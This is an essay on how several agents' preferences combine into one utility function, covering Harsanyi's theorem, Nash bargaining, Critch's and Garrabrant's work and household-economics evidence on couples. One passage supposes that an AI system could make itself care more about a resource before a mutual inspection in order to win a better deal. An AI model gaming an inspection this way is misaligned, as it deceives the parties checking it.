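Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace Harsanyi's result to two papers, from 1953 and 1955, which built a measure of social welfare out of von Neumann and Morgenstern's new theory of decisions. The aggregation theorem, from the 1955 paper, rests on three assumptions:

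1. Each member's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
2. The group's preferences meet them too.
3. If every member considers one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also considers it better, the group considers it better.

The group therefore always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂. Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the owners' utilities, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed bargaining weights that determine how much each owner's utility counts.

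*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with pieces of fruit, but it also works with the machine. Suppose the machine could also produce (6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 0). A fair coin decides between (6, 6) and (0, 0) in one gamble, and between (6, 0) and (0, 6) in another. Either way, each owner has an even chance of getting 6 or 0. Both owners are therefore indifferent between the gambles, and by the third assumption the group is too. If the group assigns 0 to (0, 0), its utility for (6, 6) must equal its utility for (6, 0) plus its utility for (0, 6).

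The first owner is also indifferent between getting 6 for certain and a 60% chance of 10 with a 40% chance of 0. If the second owner gets 0 either way, he doesn't care which of these she gets. The group's utility for (6, 0) must then be 0.6 times its utility for (10, 0). The same reasoning applies to the second owner, so the group's utilities for (10, 0) and (0, 10) fix the weights and determine its utility for every plan.

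Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, which allows zero or negative weights. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, states a version with a stronger assumption, like the third one above, that makes every weight positive. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the group departs from that stronger assumption by at most *ε*, its utility function still lies within *ε*/2 of a weighted sum.

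The second assumption takes for granted that the group already has a single utility function, which is a problem for explaining how the group comes to have one. Harsanyi's theorem gives the form that function must take, but no reason for two quarrelling owners to adopt it.

### From efficient plans to weights

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a weighted sum without assuming that the group is coherent. It assumes only that the owners want an efficient plan and can make one random choice at the start.

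We can draw each plan as a point, with the first owner's utility on the horizontal axis and the second owner's on the vertical axis. A coin toss between two plans gives a point on the straight line between them, and the coin's odds determine where. By tossing coins, the owners can reach every point in a four-sided shape whose corners are the four plans. The shape has no dents, because any line between two of its points stays inside it. Its upper right edge runs from (0, 10) to (6, 6) and on to (10, 0), and every efficient plan lies on this edge. From any other point in the shape, the owners could move up and to the right, which is better for both.

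We give the first owner's utility a weight of *w* and the second owner's a weight of 1 − *w*. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. If we slide this line up and to the right until it is about to leave the shape, the last point it touches has the highest sum. Because the shape has no dents, we can also start from any point on its upper right edge and draw a line through it that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is best. So every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum. Conversely, a plan that maximises a weighted sum is efficient if both weights are positive. If one owner's weight is zero, the machine might harm that owner without benefiting the other.

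The weighted sums are 10*w* for (10, 0), 10(1 − *w*) for (0, 10), 6 for the compromise and 4 for constant switching. The compromise has the highest sum when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 the machine does only the second owner's jobs, and above 0.6 it does only the first owner's. The machine never switches constantly, because the compromise scores higher at every weight.

The option of tossing a coin matters even if the owners never use it. Suppose the best compromise were worth 4.5 to each owner. Without a coin, no other plan would be better for both of them, yet the compromise would not maximize any weighted sum. It scores 4.5 whatever the weights, while giving one owner control of the machine scores 10*w* or 10(1 − *w*), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. With a coin, the owners can toss for control and expect 5 each, so the compromise is no longer efficient. Owners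 who refuse to leave anything to chance may therefore reasonably settle on a plan that maximizes no weighted sum.

The result extends to components that do not rank every pair of options. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon prove that a group of such components has a set of weightings instead of a single one. If the owners accepted every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, they would agree that nothing beats (6, 6) but would leave (10, 0) and (0, 10) unranked. The result also extends to one agent with several values. The LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem* recommends maximising a weighted sum of those values, and presents this as a reason to behave rationally, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not give.

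Even owners with separate machines have a reason to share a goal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents who act separately but take one another's goals into account. Suppose a small change in the first machine's work would lower the first owner's utility by 1 and raise the second owner's by 2. A small change in the second machine's work would lower the second owner's utility by 1 and raise the first owner's by 1. Making both changes would leave the first owner's utility the same and raise the second owner's by 1. Treutlein proves that, when the possible trade-offs vary smoothly, such gains remain available unless all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

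### What settles the weights

The plan (10, 0) is efficient, since any other plan would be worse for the first owner. But the second owner would never agree to it, so efficiency doesn't guarantee that both will sign. Critch lists this among the limits of his result. Each owner's choice of which plans to accept depends on what he or she would get if the talks failed.

Suppose each owner could buy a smaller machine worth 3. Neither will then accept less than 3, which leaves only the part of the edge from (3, 8) to (8, 3). In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the plan that maximises the product of the owners' gains over their fallbacks. This plan is called the Nash bargaining solution. For the compromise at (6, 6), the product is 3 × 3 = 9. A plan that favours the first owner a little more, such as (7, 4.5), gives only 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the owners choose the compromise.

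Suppose instead that the first owner can afford a machine worth 6 to her, while the second can't afford one. The compromise is also worth 6 to her, so it gives her no reason to share. The Nash solution becomes (8, 3), where the owners gain 2 and 3 over what they would have without sharing, and the product of their gains is 6. They can reach it by tossing a fair coin between (10, 0) and (6, 6). The first owner gets more because she has a better alternative to sharing, although neither owner's preferences have changed.

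The first owner's weight at this point is 0.6, which gives (10, 0), (6, 6) and every coin toss between them the same sum, 6. The weight alone gives the machine no reason to choose the fair coin over any other, so the owners must specify the coin as well. The corner (6, 6) maximizes the sum for any first-owner weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Points and pairs of weights match one to one only where the edge curves smoothly.

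Nash derived this solution from four conditions: the result must be efficient, treat the parties symmetrically, not depend on the units in which they measure utility, and stay the same if options they would not have chosen disappear. Later work showed that if two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that talks will break down, their agreement approaches Nash's solution as that chance shrinks. An alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could hope for, and it can select a different point.

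The owners can't avoid all this by giving each other equal weight, because equal weight means nothing until they have a common unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory lets us multiply a person's utilities by any positive number without changing that person's preferences. If we multiply the second owner's utilities by 10, the plans become (10, 0), (0, 100), (6, 60) and (4, 40). With equal weights, the machine does only the second owner's jobs. To keep the compromise, the first owner needs a weight between about 0.87 and 0.94. The Nash solution doesn't change, because every product is ten times larger.

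Some writers want to put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them, for instance by making them vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein shows that this can produce agreements that somebody should refuse. In his example, two players each get 0 if they act alone. A concession by the first would lower her utility by 1 and raise the other's by 3. Their utilities already vary equally, so the rule gives them equal weight and requires the concession, which leaves the first player worse off than she would be with no agreement.

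The owners may also fight over their fallbacks. The first owner can claim that her smaller machine would be worth 7, and if the second believes her, he will concede more. She might even spend money to make the claim true, which could use up some of what the two expect to save on switching between jobs. Nash considered a version in which each party first chooses a threat to carry out if talks fail, and Treutlein shows that this can leave one party worse off than if there had been no bargaining at all. With three or more owners, some may also do better by leaving to form their own group, and the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this.

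### When the owners disagree about the weather

So far the owners have agreed about the facts. Now suppose the first owner gives rain a 90% chance and the second gives it 10%, and the machine will see whether it rains before it starts work. The plans have the same values as before, whether or not it rains.

The owners could program the machine to do the first owner's jobs if it rains and the second owner's if it stays dry. The first owner expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 from this policy. The second expects the same, since he gives dry weather a 90% chance. Both prefer this policy to the compromise, which gives each of them 6.

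No fixed weights produce this policy. After rain, the machine must choose (10, 0) over (6, 6), so the first owner's weight must be at least 0.6. After a dry day, it must choose (0, 10) over (6, 6), so her weight must be at most 0.4. A machine that kept the same weights whatever it saw would miss a deal that both owners want. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between two owners who disagree about whether the cake will look red or green. Beforehand, each owner expects a value of 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever guessed the colour correctly, and 20 if they share it.

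Critch proved that a machine following any efficient policy must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the machine has since observed. If *h* stands for those observations, the ratio of the weights changes from *w*₁ : *w*₂ to *w*₁*P*₁(*h*) : *w*₂*P*₂(*h*), where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the owners' probabilities.

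If the owners start with equal weights, the first owner's weight after rain is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. As shares of the total, these are 0.9 and 0.1. After a dry day, the shares are reversed. The conditions above hold in both cases, and they would hold for any starting weight for the first owner from 1/7 to 6/7. If the owners had the same beliefs, they would agree on the probability of every observation, so their shares would never change and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

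Over time the shift can become extreme. Suppose the arrangement lasts ten days, each owner's forecast stays the same, and it rains on nine of the days. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by nine, and the dry day divides it by nine. If they started with equal weights, hers is now about 43 million times his. He accepted this possibility because he expected mostly dry days, which would have shifted the weights in his favour.

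Critch describes the machine as settling a series of bets. Its policy isn't efficient if the owners still want to make a bet that it could settle. He also shows that an efficient policy is the best one for a single agent that believes it lives in one of two worlds. In one, the first owner's beliefs are true and her utility is the right one to maximise, and in the other the same holds for the second owner. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, which it revises as evidence comes in.

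So a single utility function exists in this case, but it covers these imaginary worlds as well as the jobs. An observer would see the machine's goal appear to change with the weather. Critch suggests that people who work roughly this way might experience the change as discovering the answer to a moral question. This partly answers nostalgebraist, who wondered why an AI should have one permanent goal. Two components can make a perfectly efficient agreement and still produce a collective whose working priorities drift as long as it keeps learning.

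The result assumes that each owner knows the other's beliefs and does not want to change his or her own. If the second owner suspects that the first has seen a weather forecast, he should take her confidence into account before betting against her. After they talk, she might give rain a 55% chance and he might give it 45%. The weather policy would then be worth only 5.5 to each, and they would return to the compromise. The owners may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves for later work.

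Like the two Alices, the owners need a commitment, because whoever loses the bet will want to back out. Each expects to win, so both are likely to underestimate how soon one of them will want to break the agreement.

### The cake that nobody can divide

Now suppose the machine has one cake to give away and can't cut it. Each owner gets a utility of 1 from having the cake and 0 from not having it. Many people would think the owners should toss a coin.

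The weighted sum is *w* if the first owner gets the cake and 1 − *w* if the second does. A fair toss is worth 0.5*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5. The machine prefers to give the cake to the first owner if *w* is above 0.5 and to the second if *w* is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three options are equally good, so the machine may toss the coin but has no reason to. If the cake were then slightly more useful to the first owner, the machine would give it to her. No weights make the toss strictly better than both other options, because the expected utility of a gamble can't be higher than the utility of its best outcome.

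Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond. Amartya Sen developed it in 1970, and Harsanyi replied in 1975. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, the objection challenges the independence condition. If the group doesn't mind which owner gets the cake, independence implies that swapping one owner for the other inside a gamble makes no difference. A fair toss is then no better than giving the cake to the second owner whichever way the coin lands.

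The two Alices' coin toss over their switch has the same problem, since a single agent maximising a weighted sum of their utilities would never insist on tossing.

One possible defence is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning a cake in a fair toss may be better than receiving the same cake through favouritism. If the utility function includes this difference, a coherent group can strictly prefer the toss. This is reasonable if the owners care about the procedure. But if we add details to the outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, even the twitching of Rohin Shah's robot.

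The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant accepts the objection and gives up independence. He proposes that a group should multiply its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. For the cake, a fair toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while giving it to either owner for certain gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the group strictly prefers the toss. If we measure each member's utility from the fallback, his proposal is Nash's rule applied to a whole plan.

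Garrabrant illustrates the idea with a married couple who are choosing a city. The wife prefers Atlanta, and the husband prefers Boston by a wider margin. He may also get an important job in California. We can give them these utilities:

| City | Wife | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 |
| Boston | 4 | 6 |
| California | 4 | 20 |

If there is no job, they choose Boston, where the product is 24, over Atlanta, where it is 12. But suppose the husband has an 80% chance of getting the job, in which case they will move to California. If Boston is their second choice, the wife expects 4 and the husband expects 17.2, for a product of 68.8. If Atlanta is their second choice, they expect 4.4 and 16.4, for a product of about 72.2. So they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the husband already gets what he wants in most cases. This violates independence, since adding the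 same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between them.

Garrabrant says a stranger can't exploit this couple by offering them Boston for a penny after they learn that the husband didn't get the job. They would once have preferred Boston, but they will decline because they made their plan with both possibilities in mind and keep to it after one is ruled out. One reader objected that the husband would still be happier in Boston, and that the couple would do better if he compensated his wife for moving there. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes they have no efficient way to do that.

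### An agreement made in advance

Several participants in these discussions think that fairness gives no reason to abandon utility functions. Members can bargain over the whole plan before they know how things will turn out, then have a single maximiser carry out the plan they choose. In the cake example, the owners toss a coin once and build a machine that serves the winner, which is then an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Before the toss, both owners are better off agreeing to it than fighting over the cake.

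The same reply works for Garrabrant's couple. Their plan is efficient, so it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities for some fixed weights. Suppose the wife has a weight of 0.8 and the husband 0.2. California then scores 7.2, Atlanta 5.2 and Boston 4.4, which gives the plan they made. Before the job came up, they chose Boston, which fits a weighted sum only if the wife's weight was at most two thirds. The prospect of the job changes the weights they agree on, but each agreement still fits a weighted sum. They look incoherent only if we expect the same weights to apply to both bargains.

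The reply is strong if the members can foresee everything that matters and can bind themselves to the plan. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, doubts that they usually can. The owner who loses the toss has a strong reason to back out. The owners also can't observe each other's utilities, so each can gain by lying about them. And they can't list in advance every situation the machine will face. Once a single maximiser is in charge, neither owner can protect an interest they forgot to mention.

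For this reason Ngo expects groups to bargain over procedures that each member has an incentive to follow honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Similarly, he expects both spouses in a marriage to prefer keeping some power, even if some of their decisions then conflict. It might be most efficient for one spouse to make every decision while giving full weight to the other's wishes, but the other would have little reason to trust that this would last.

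Ngo's alternative, described in *Coalitional agency*, treats an agent's goals as components that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a general goal of making its other goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the rest. Outside incentives affect the bargaining but don't dominate it. A goal that gains influence early may keep it even when the other components become much more intelligent, just as childhood goals can still affect what a person does as an adult. In this picture, an agent with one simple goal is the extreme case where the drive to systematise wins every negotiation.

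Commitment is again the weak point. Ngo asks what would make agreements between an agent's components binding when nobody outside can enforce them. For example, an earlier self may have made a promise that later proves burdensome and mistaken. He tentatively answers that a self that breaks its predecessors' promises has little reason to expect its successors to keep its own. He calls the idea speculative and has not yet made it precise.

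Two AI systems may be able to solve part of the problem in another way. They could watch each other build a successor with a merged utility function, then shut down and hand over their resources to it, so that no loser would remain to back out. Ngo accepts that this could work if each system has a utility function written in its code, but he doesn't think it would work for neural networks whose goals nobody can read. He adds that a system could even make itself care more about the cake before the inspection, in order to get a better deal.

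Other critics argue that coalitions are unstable, because the members can always choose a leader at random and become a single maximiser. With the indivisible cake, they lose nothing by doing this. But if the owners of the machine flip a coin for complete control, each expects 5, while the compromise gives each of them 6. Choosing a leader at random is therefore wasteful whenever a good compromise is available. Ngo concedes that coalitions can collapse into rule by one member, as countries can fall into dictatorship. He argues that dictatorships tend to fall behind other countries, although another participant expected the other countries' advantage to end once AI can do most human work.

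Ngo expects the two pictures to converge for an agent that plans well enough to account for every consideration. But he thinks even AI systems far more capable than humans would fall short of this, and would need components that can object to a clever plan for reasons the planner cannot represent.

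## Whether couples act like one decision maker

Economists have used couples to test almost exactly what the argument predicts. For a long time they used the unitary model, which treats a household as one person with one utility function. Its two classic defences match the two routes to a single goal. In 1956 Paul Samuelson described a family whose members agree on a common ranking, and Gary Becker later described one in which a dominant member's preferences prevail. The model is convenient, but in *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) mention the complaint that it does not fully follow the basic economic principle of starting from individuals.

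Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney in 1981, modeled the household as two spouses who bargain instead of a single decision maker. Each spouse has a fallback if they can't agree, such as life after a divorce, and the household's choices change when a fallback improves. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak argued in 1993 that the fallback is often a marriage in which the spouses have stopped cooperating.

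Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from 1988, assumes only that spouses reach an efficient result, however they bargain. Like the two owners of the machine, the spouses then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. But the weights may depend on their incomes, prices and what each could expect after a divorce.

Suppose two partners share 100 a month, and each one's utility is the logarithm of what they spend. Going from 10 to 20 then adds as much utility as going from 50 to 100. If the first partner has a weight of *w* and spends *x*, the couple maximises *w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*). At the best division, moving a little money between them does not change the sum, so *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*). This gives *x* = 100*w*, so a partner with a weight of 0.5 gets 50.

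Now suppose the first partner's pay rises and the second's falls by the same amount. They still have 100 between them, but if her weight rises to 0.6, she gets 60. Both divisions are efficient, but a couple maximising a fixed utility function wouldn't divide 100 equally one month and 60–40 the next. Under the unitary model, the division depends only on the couple's total income and not on who earned it, which economists call income pooling.

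### Who receives the money

Earnings are a poor test of whether couples pool their income, because couples decide about work and spending together. A British policy change in the late 1970s provided a better test by transferring a substantial child allowance to wives. Economists used the Family Expenditure Survey to study what families bought, especially clothing, since it is usually clear who will wear it. Around the time of the change, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's.

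Later work on a much wider range of goods again suggested that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in fashion or in the position of women is a less likely explanation, although parents and childless couples may have been following different trends anyway.

Price changes can also test whether a household maximises a single utility function. Suppose we give a shopper just enough money to make up for any small price rise. If the shopper maximises one utility function, a rise in the price of tea changes coffee purchases by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this symmetry in a series of Canadian spending surveys. For two-person households, they rejected both symmetry and income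 pooling, but they did not reject symmetry for people living alone. If the theory of consumer choice were simply wrong, people living alone should have failed the symmetry test too.

The collective model lets couples break the symmetry, but only in a restricted way. A price change can affect purchases by shifting the relative weight between the two partners. Every departure from symmetry must come from changes in that one number, which limits how much the departures can vary from good to good. Browning and Chiappori could not reject any of the model's restrictions.

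The same reasoning gives a test that doesn't need price changes. For example, shifting some income to the wife, with total spending unchanged, might raise spending on her clothes by 4 and lower spending on beer by 2. Having wealthy relatives nearby might also strengthen her position, but only enough to raise spending on her clothes by 2. If the relatives matter only through the weights, spending on beer should fall by 1. If it didn't fall at all, the collective model would be wrong about this couple.

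Attanasio and Lechene (2014), in *Efficient Responses to Targeted Cash Transfers*, applied a test of this kind to a large cash-transfer programme in rural Mexico. They used two influences on the weights, the transfer itself, which the programme paid to women and allocated at random, and the relative size and wealth of the spouses' family networks. They could not reject efficiency. Their collective model explained how the programme changed the mix of foods that families bought, and it predicted the effects of extra income better than a unitary model.

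*Household Responses to Cash Transfers* (De Rock, Potoms and Tommasi, 2022) found more mixed results in data from the same programme. The households met the collective model's conditions six months after the programme began, but not twelve months after the first transfer. The later failure could mean that couples had started to waste money, or that the equations no longer described their food purchases well.

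Researchers have also tested the collective model in France, Indonesia, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, and have usually been unable to reject efficiency. Failing to reject efficiency is weaker evidence than measuring it directly, because spending surveys may be too imprecise to reveal a small amount of waste. The evidence against pooling is stronger. In *Income and Outcomes* (1994), Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues assumed efficiency and estimated how childless Canadian couples divided their spending. How much a couple spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's lifetime wealth.

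Even a couple that pools its income may not have a shared goal. *Distributional effects in household models* analyses partners who decide separately how much to contribute to things they both enjoy, and finds that they can pool income within limits. For example, suppose two partners earn 120 in total and each can pay towards heating their home. Each one's utility is the logarithm of his or her own private spending plus the logarithm of the couple's total spending on heating. Each pays for heating until another unit spent on it would add only as much utility as a unit of private spending, so they spend 40 on heating and 40 each on themselves.

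If they earn 60 each, both pay 20 towards the heating. If they earn 70 and 50, they pay 30 and 10, and their consumption stays the same. The arrangement is still wasteful, because neither counts the other's comfort and so both pay too little. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the amounts, so each partner's outcome can be scored as 40 × 40 = 1,600. If they spent 60 on heating and 30 each on themselves, the score would be 30 × 60 = 1,800. They stop acting as if they pooled their incomes only when one partner earns less than 40 and contributes nothing. Until then, an economist who tested only for pooling would mistake this couple for one decision maker.

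### Farm plots in Burkina Faso

Waste is easier to measure in a household's farming than in its shopping. In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often grow the same crop on separate plots, and the household can move labour and manure between the plots. Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, analysed a survey of 150 households in six villages. Interviewers visited about every ten days over three growing seasons and recorded the work, inputs and harvests on 4,655 plots.

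We can test whether spouses are efficient without knowing what they want. Suppose they have two identical plots of millet. On either plot, the first load of manure adds 100 kilograms to the harvest, the second adds 60 and the third adds 30. Three loads on his plot add 190 kilograms, while two on his and one on hers add 260. However they would have divided the 190, they can divide the 260 so that both get more. Efficient spouses should therefore farm similar plots with similar intensity.

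The households in Udry's survey did not act like one decision maker. He compared plots planted with the same crop in the same household and year, allowing for size, soil and location. Women's plots yielded less than men's by over 30% of the average yield, or by about 20% when he measured output in logarithms. For white sorghum, the gap was 47% of that crop's average yield. The men and children of the household put less labour into the women's plots, and nearly all the manure went to the men's. Simply comparing all plots would have hidden the gap, since women's plots produced more per hectare overall, at least partly because women grew different crops.

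Udry estimated that households could have produced 5.89% more of these crops by moving the labour and fertiliser they already used between their own plots. Moving them between the plots of different households in the same village would have raised output by an estimated 13%. So spouses wasted less than neighbours, who had almost no way of hiring labour or renting land from one another.

Udry could not rule out that the women had worse land, but by the measures he had, their land was at least as good as the men's. The gap persisted on plots within 100 metres of the home, where walking time hardly matters, and he could not reject the hypothesis that men and women farmed with the same technology. But he found no significant gap in the Sahel, the poorest region.

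Control of the household may affect yields, as well as the farmer's sex. Udry found that household heads had higher yields than the other men in their households, who were mostly their sons. The difference was about 18% of the average yield. In other data from Burkina Faso, heads again had the highest yields, and men and women who were not heads had similar yields. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) repeated Udry's test and rejected efficiency for both extended and nuclear families. In nuclear families, though, yields on individual plots were close to those on plots the family farmed together.

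Unmeasured differences between plots could still explain part of the gap. In *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, Nikiema and Bitibale (2024) say it is unresolved whether observed or unobserved factors cause the productivity difference between men and women. Udry's 6% estimate of the waste is therefore best read as assuming that his controls for land quality were good enough.

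Udry hypothesizes that couples leave this gain unclaimed because of land rights. A household keeps its claim to land by using it, and he suspects that a wife could likewise lose her plot if she repeatedly lent it to her husband. Suppose the plot is worth 10 a year to her if she farms it and would produce 13 if her husband did. He could pay her 11 and keep 2. She would gain 1 in each year that he paid, but lose 10 in each year after her claim lapsed. Lending him the plot is therefore efficient this year but weakens her fallback in every later year.

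Couples also have trouble exchanging labour. Husbands sometimes compensate their wives informally for work on the men's plots, but couples argue about how much work the wives have done. Udry found no reports of wives compensating their husbands. Insecure rights and work that is hard to monitor can keep two people from a deal that would benefit both, even when they live together and know each other well.

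### Hiding money from a spouse

Efficient bargaining also requires both partners to know how much there is to share. In the Philippines, many wives manage the household's money, and husbands are expected by custom to hand over their earnings. Filipinos call secretly keeping some back *kupit*. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, tested how such behaviour depends on what the other spouse can see.

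She recruited 146 couples through a rural bank and gave each person 200 pesos, about a day's wage. Each person could take a clothing voucher that only they could use, or deposit the money in their own account, their spouse's account or a joint account. She randomly assigned the couples to three conditions. In the private condition, the spouses were in separate rooms, and neither was told what the other had received or chosen. In the public condition, they knew they would see each other's choices afterwards, but they could not talk first. In the negotiation condition, they had to discuss each choice before making it.

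A lottery sometimes replaced people's choices with a random outcome, so anyone in the private condition whose spouse discovered the result could blame bad luck.

| Choice | Private | Public | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men: voucher for themselves | 25% | 58% | 30% |
| Men: own account | 52% | 23% | 32% |
| Men: wife's or joint account | 23% | 19% | 38% |
| Women: voucher for themselves | 38% | 40% | 28% |
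| Women: own account | 54% | 35% | 52% |
| Women: husband's or joint account | 8% | 25% | 20% |

When their choices were private, about half of the men put the money in their own accounts. When their wives would find out, most chose the voucher, which a wife could not easily take back. Ashraf compares this to going to the bar on the way home. The husband takes a little control by deciding how to spend the money before his wife can object. If the couple had one utility function, his choice would not depend on whether his wife would find out.

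Talking with their wives first doubled the share of men who used their wife's account or a joint one, from 19% in the public condition to 38%. Some wives told their husbands to remember that they had a family, or repeated a child's name until the men decided. Ashraf's explanation is that a husband can claim he misunderstood if his wife hasn't said what she wants, but not if she has just told him.

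Control over savings seemed to matter more than gender. Among men who said that their wives alone made the savings decisions, the share choosing the voucher was about 65 percentage points higher in public than in private. Among women whose husbands made the savings decisions, it was about 60 points higher. These groups were very small, with about 36 men and 19 women spread over the three conditions, so the pattern is more credible than the exact figures.

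Hiding money can also be costly. In another set of choices, 21% of the participants gave up some money to get a deposit instead of cash, for example by taking 175 pesos in an account over 200 in hand. Men gave up an average of about 22 pesos in private and 9 in public. Ashraf treats this as a sign of inefficiency between spouses, but part of the cost may reflect a conflict within one person, since some participants said they didn't trust themselves with the cash.

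Putting one partner in charge of the money is not enough to create a single decision maker. Only 61% of the husbands said they handed over all their income, and the others still controlled how much their wives had to manage.

### Promises that spouses renegotiate

Even an efficient agreement may not last when the partners' fortunes change. Spouses could agree at the start how to divide their income whatever happened, but they have few legal ways to enforce that promise. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three possibilities. Under full commitment, the weights on the two spouses' utilities never change. Under no commitment, the spouses bargain afresh in each period. Under limited commitment, they keep to the plan until one of them would be better off leaving, and then change the weights just enough to make that partner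 stay.

Suppose, for example, that a couple has 100 a year and the husband's fallback is always 30. The wife's is usually 30 too, but it rises temporarily to 55 when she receives a good job offer. For simplicity, assume they judge each year separately. With no commitment, each gets his or her own fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the 100.

| Year | Wife's fallback | Her share: full commitment | Her share: limited commitment | Her share: no commitment |
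|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The fallbacks are the same in the first and fourth years, but under limited commitment the wife gets more in the fourth because the new weights remain after the job offer has gone. An economist can therefore tell limited commitment from no commitment by checking whether past news still affects what a couple does.

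In *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, Mazzocco (2007) devised a test of whether new information changes how spouses share consumption. He found that it does, and so rejected full commitment, but his test could not distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. Theloudis and colleagues added past information to the test and applied it to two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey.

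They studied how unexpected wage changes affected working hours. A spouse with more bargaining power can take more leisure, which leaves more work for the other. After allowing for the usual effects of wages and wealth, they found that good news about one spouse's wage reduced that spouse's hours and increased the partner's. Wage news from several earlier periods had effects in the same directions. These results fit limited commitment, and they rejected both alternatives for the sample as a whole. But couples varied a great deal, and many behaved as if they were fully committed.

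Changes in divorce law can affect the weights as a job offer can. In 2015, Alessandra Voena used a limited-commitment model to study laws that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Suppose such a law raises the wife's fallback in the example from 30 to 45 in the first year. With limited commitment, her share stays at 50 because that is still more than her fallback. With no commitment, her share rises to 57.5, even if neither spouse ever considers leaving. A law that raised her fallback above 50 would change the division in both cases.

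The degree of commitment also affects which plans a couple will adopt. Suppose both partners work, earn 100 together and take 50 each. If the wife gave up her job to run the home and help her husband's career, they would have 120, but her fallback would drop to 20 and his would rise to 65. Under full commitment, they could take 60 each. Under limited commitment, he would demand 65, leaving her 55, so she would still agree. With no commitment, she would get 20 plus half of the remaining 35, or 37.5. Like the wife who won't lend her plot, she would reasonably refuse, even though the plan would make the couple richer.

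But more commitment is not always better for the spouses. Theloudis and colleagues note that limits on commitment can protect partners from economic abuse and let them leave a bad marriage. This supports Richard Ngo's view that both spouses may want to keep some power even if that makes the couple less efficient.

Renegotiation can make a couple look inconsistent even when neither partner is. Suppose one partner values next year's utility at 90% of this year's and the other values it at 50%, and each applies the same discount to every further year. They give each other equal weight and must choose between a benefit worth 10 to each of them in five years and one worth 12 to each in six. Averaged across the two partners, the present value of the earlier benefit is about 3.1 and that of the later one is about 3.3, so they plan to wait.

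Five years later, the partners choose between 10 now and 12 next year. If they again give each other equal weight, the later benefit is worth 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, so they take the 10. Under the original plan, the patient partner would have almost all the influence by now, because the impatient one had cared so little about events that far in the future. The impatient partner therefore has good reason to reopen the bargain.

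*Consume now or later?* examined whether differences in partners' patience could explain apparently inconsistent choices in household purchase data. Limited differences, with renegotiation, could account for the choices of 98.4% of the sample without assuming that any individual was inconsistent. The data covered only a short period, which makes a good fit easier, so the result shows that the explanation is possible more than that it is correct.

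Many couples seem to compromise efficiently, but not all, and the weight each partner's preferences get changes over time. A utility function that fits a couple's choices this year may stop fitting when one partner changes jobs, even though neither partner's preferences have changed.

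## How an addict bargains with and restrains a later self

A smoker who resolves to quit and lights up the next day looks as inconsistent as a couple who reopen an old agreement, even though the smoker decides alone. One way to explain this is to treat the person at each moment as a separate component. These components share a body and a memory, but each gives extra weight to its own present.

Suppose a smoker gets 6 units of pleasure from a cigarette when she smokes it and 10 units of harm the next day, in coughing, lost money and regret. Suppose also that she gives anything in the future half weight. A day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the cigarette is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and she plans to refuse it. When somebody offers her one, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full. The cigarette is now worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, so she smokes it. Economists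 call this change a "preference reversal" and the extra weight she gives to the present "present bias".

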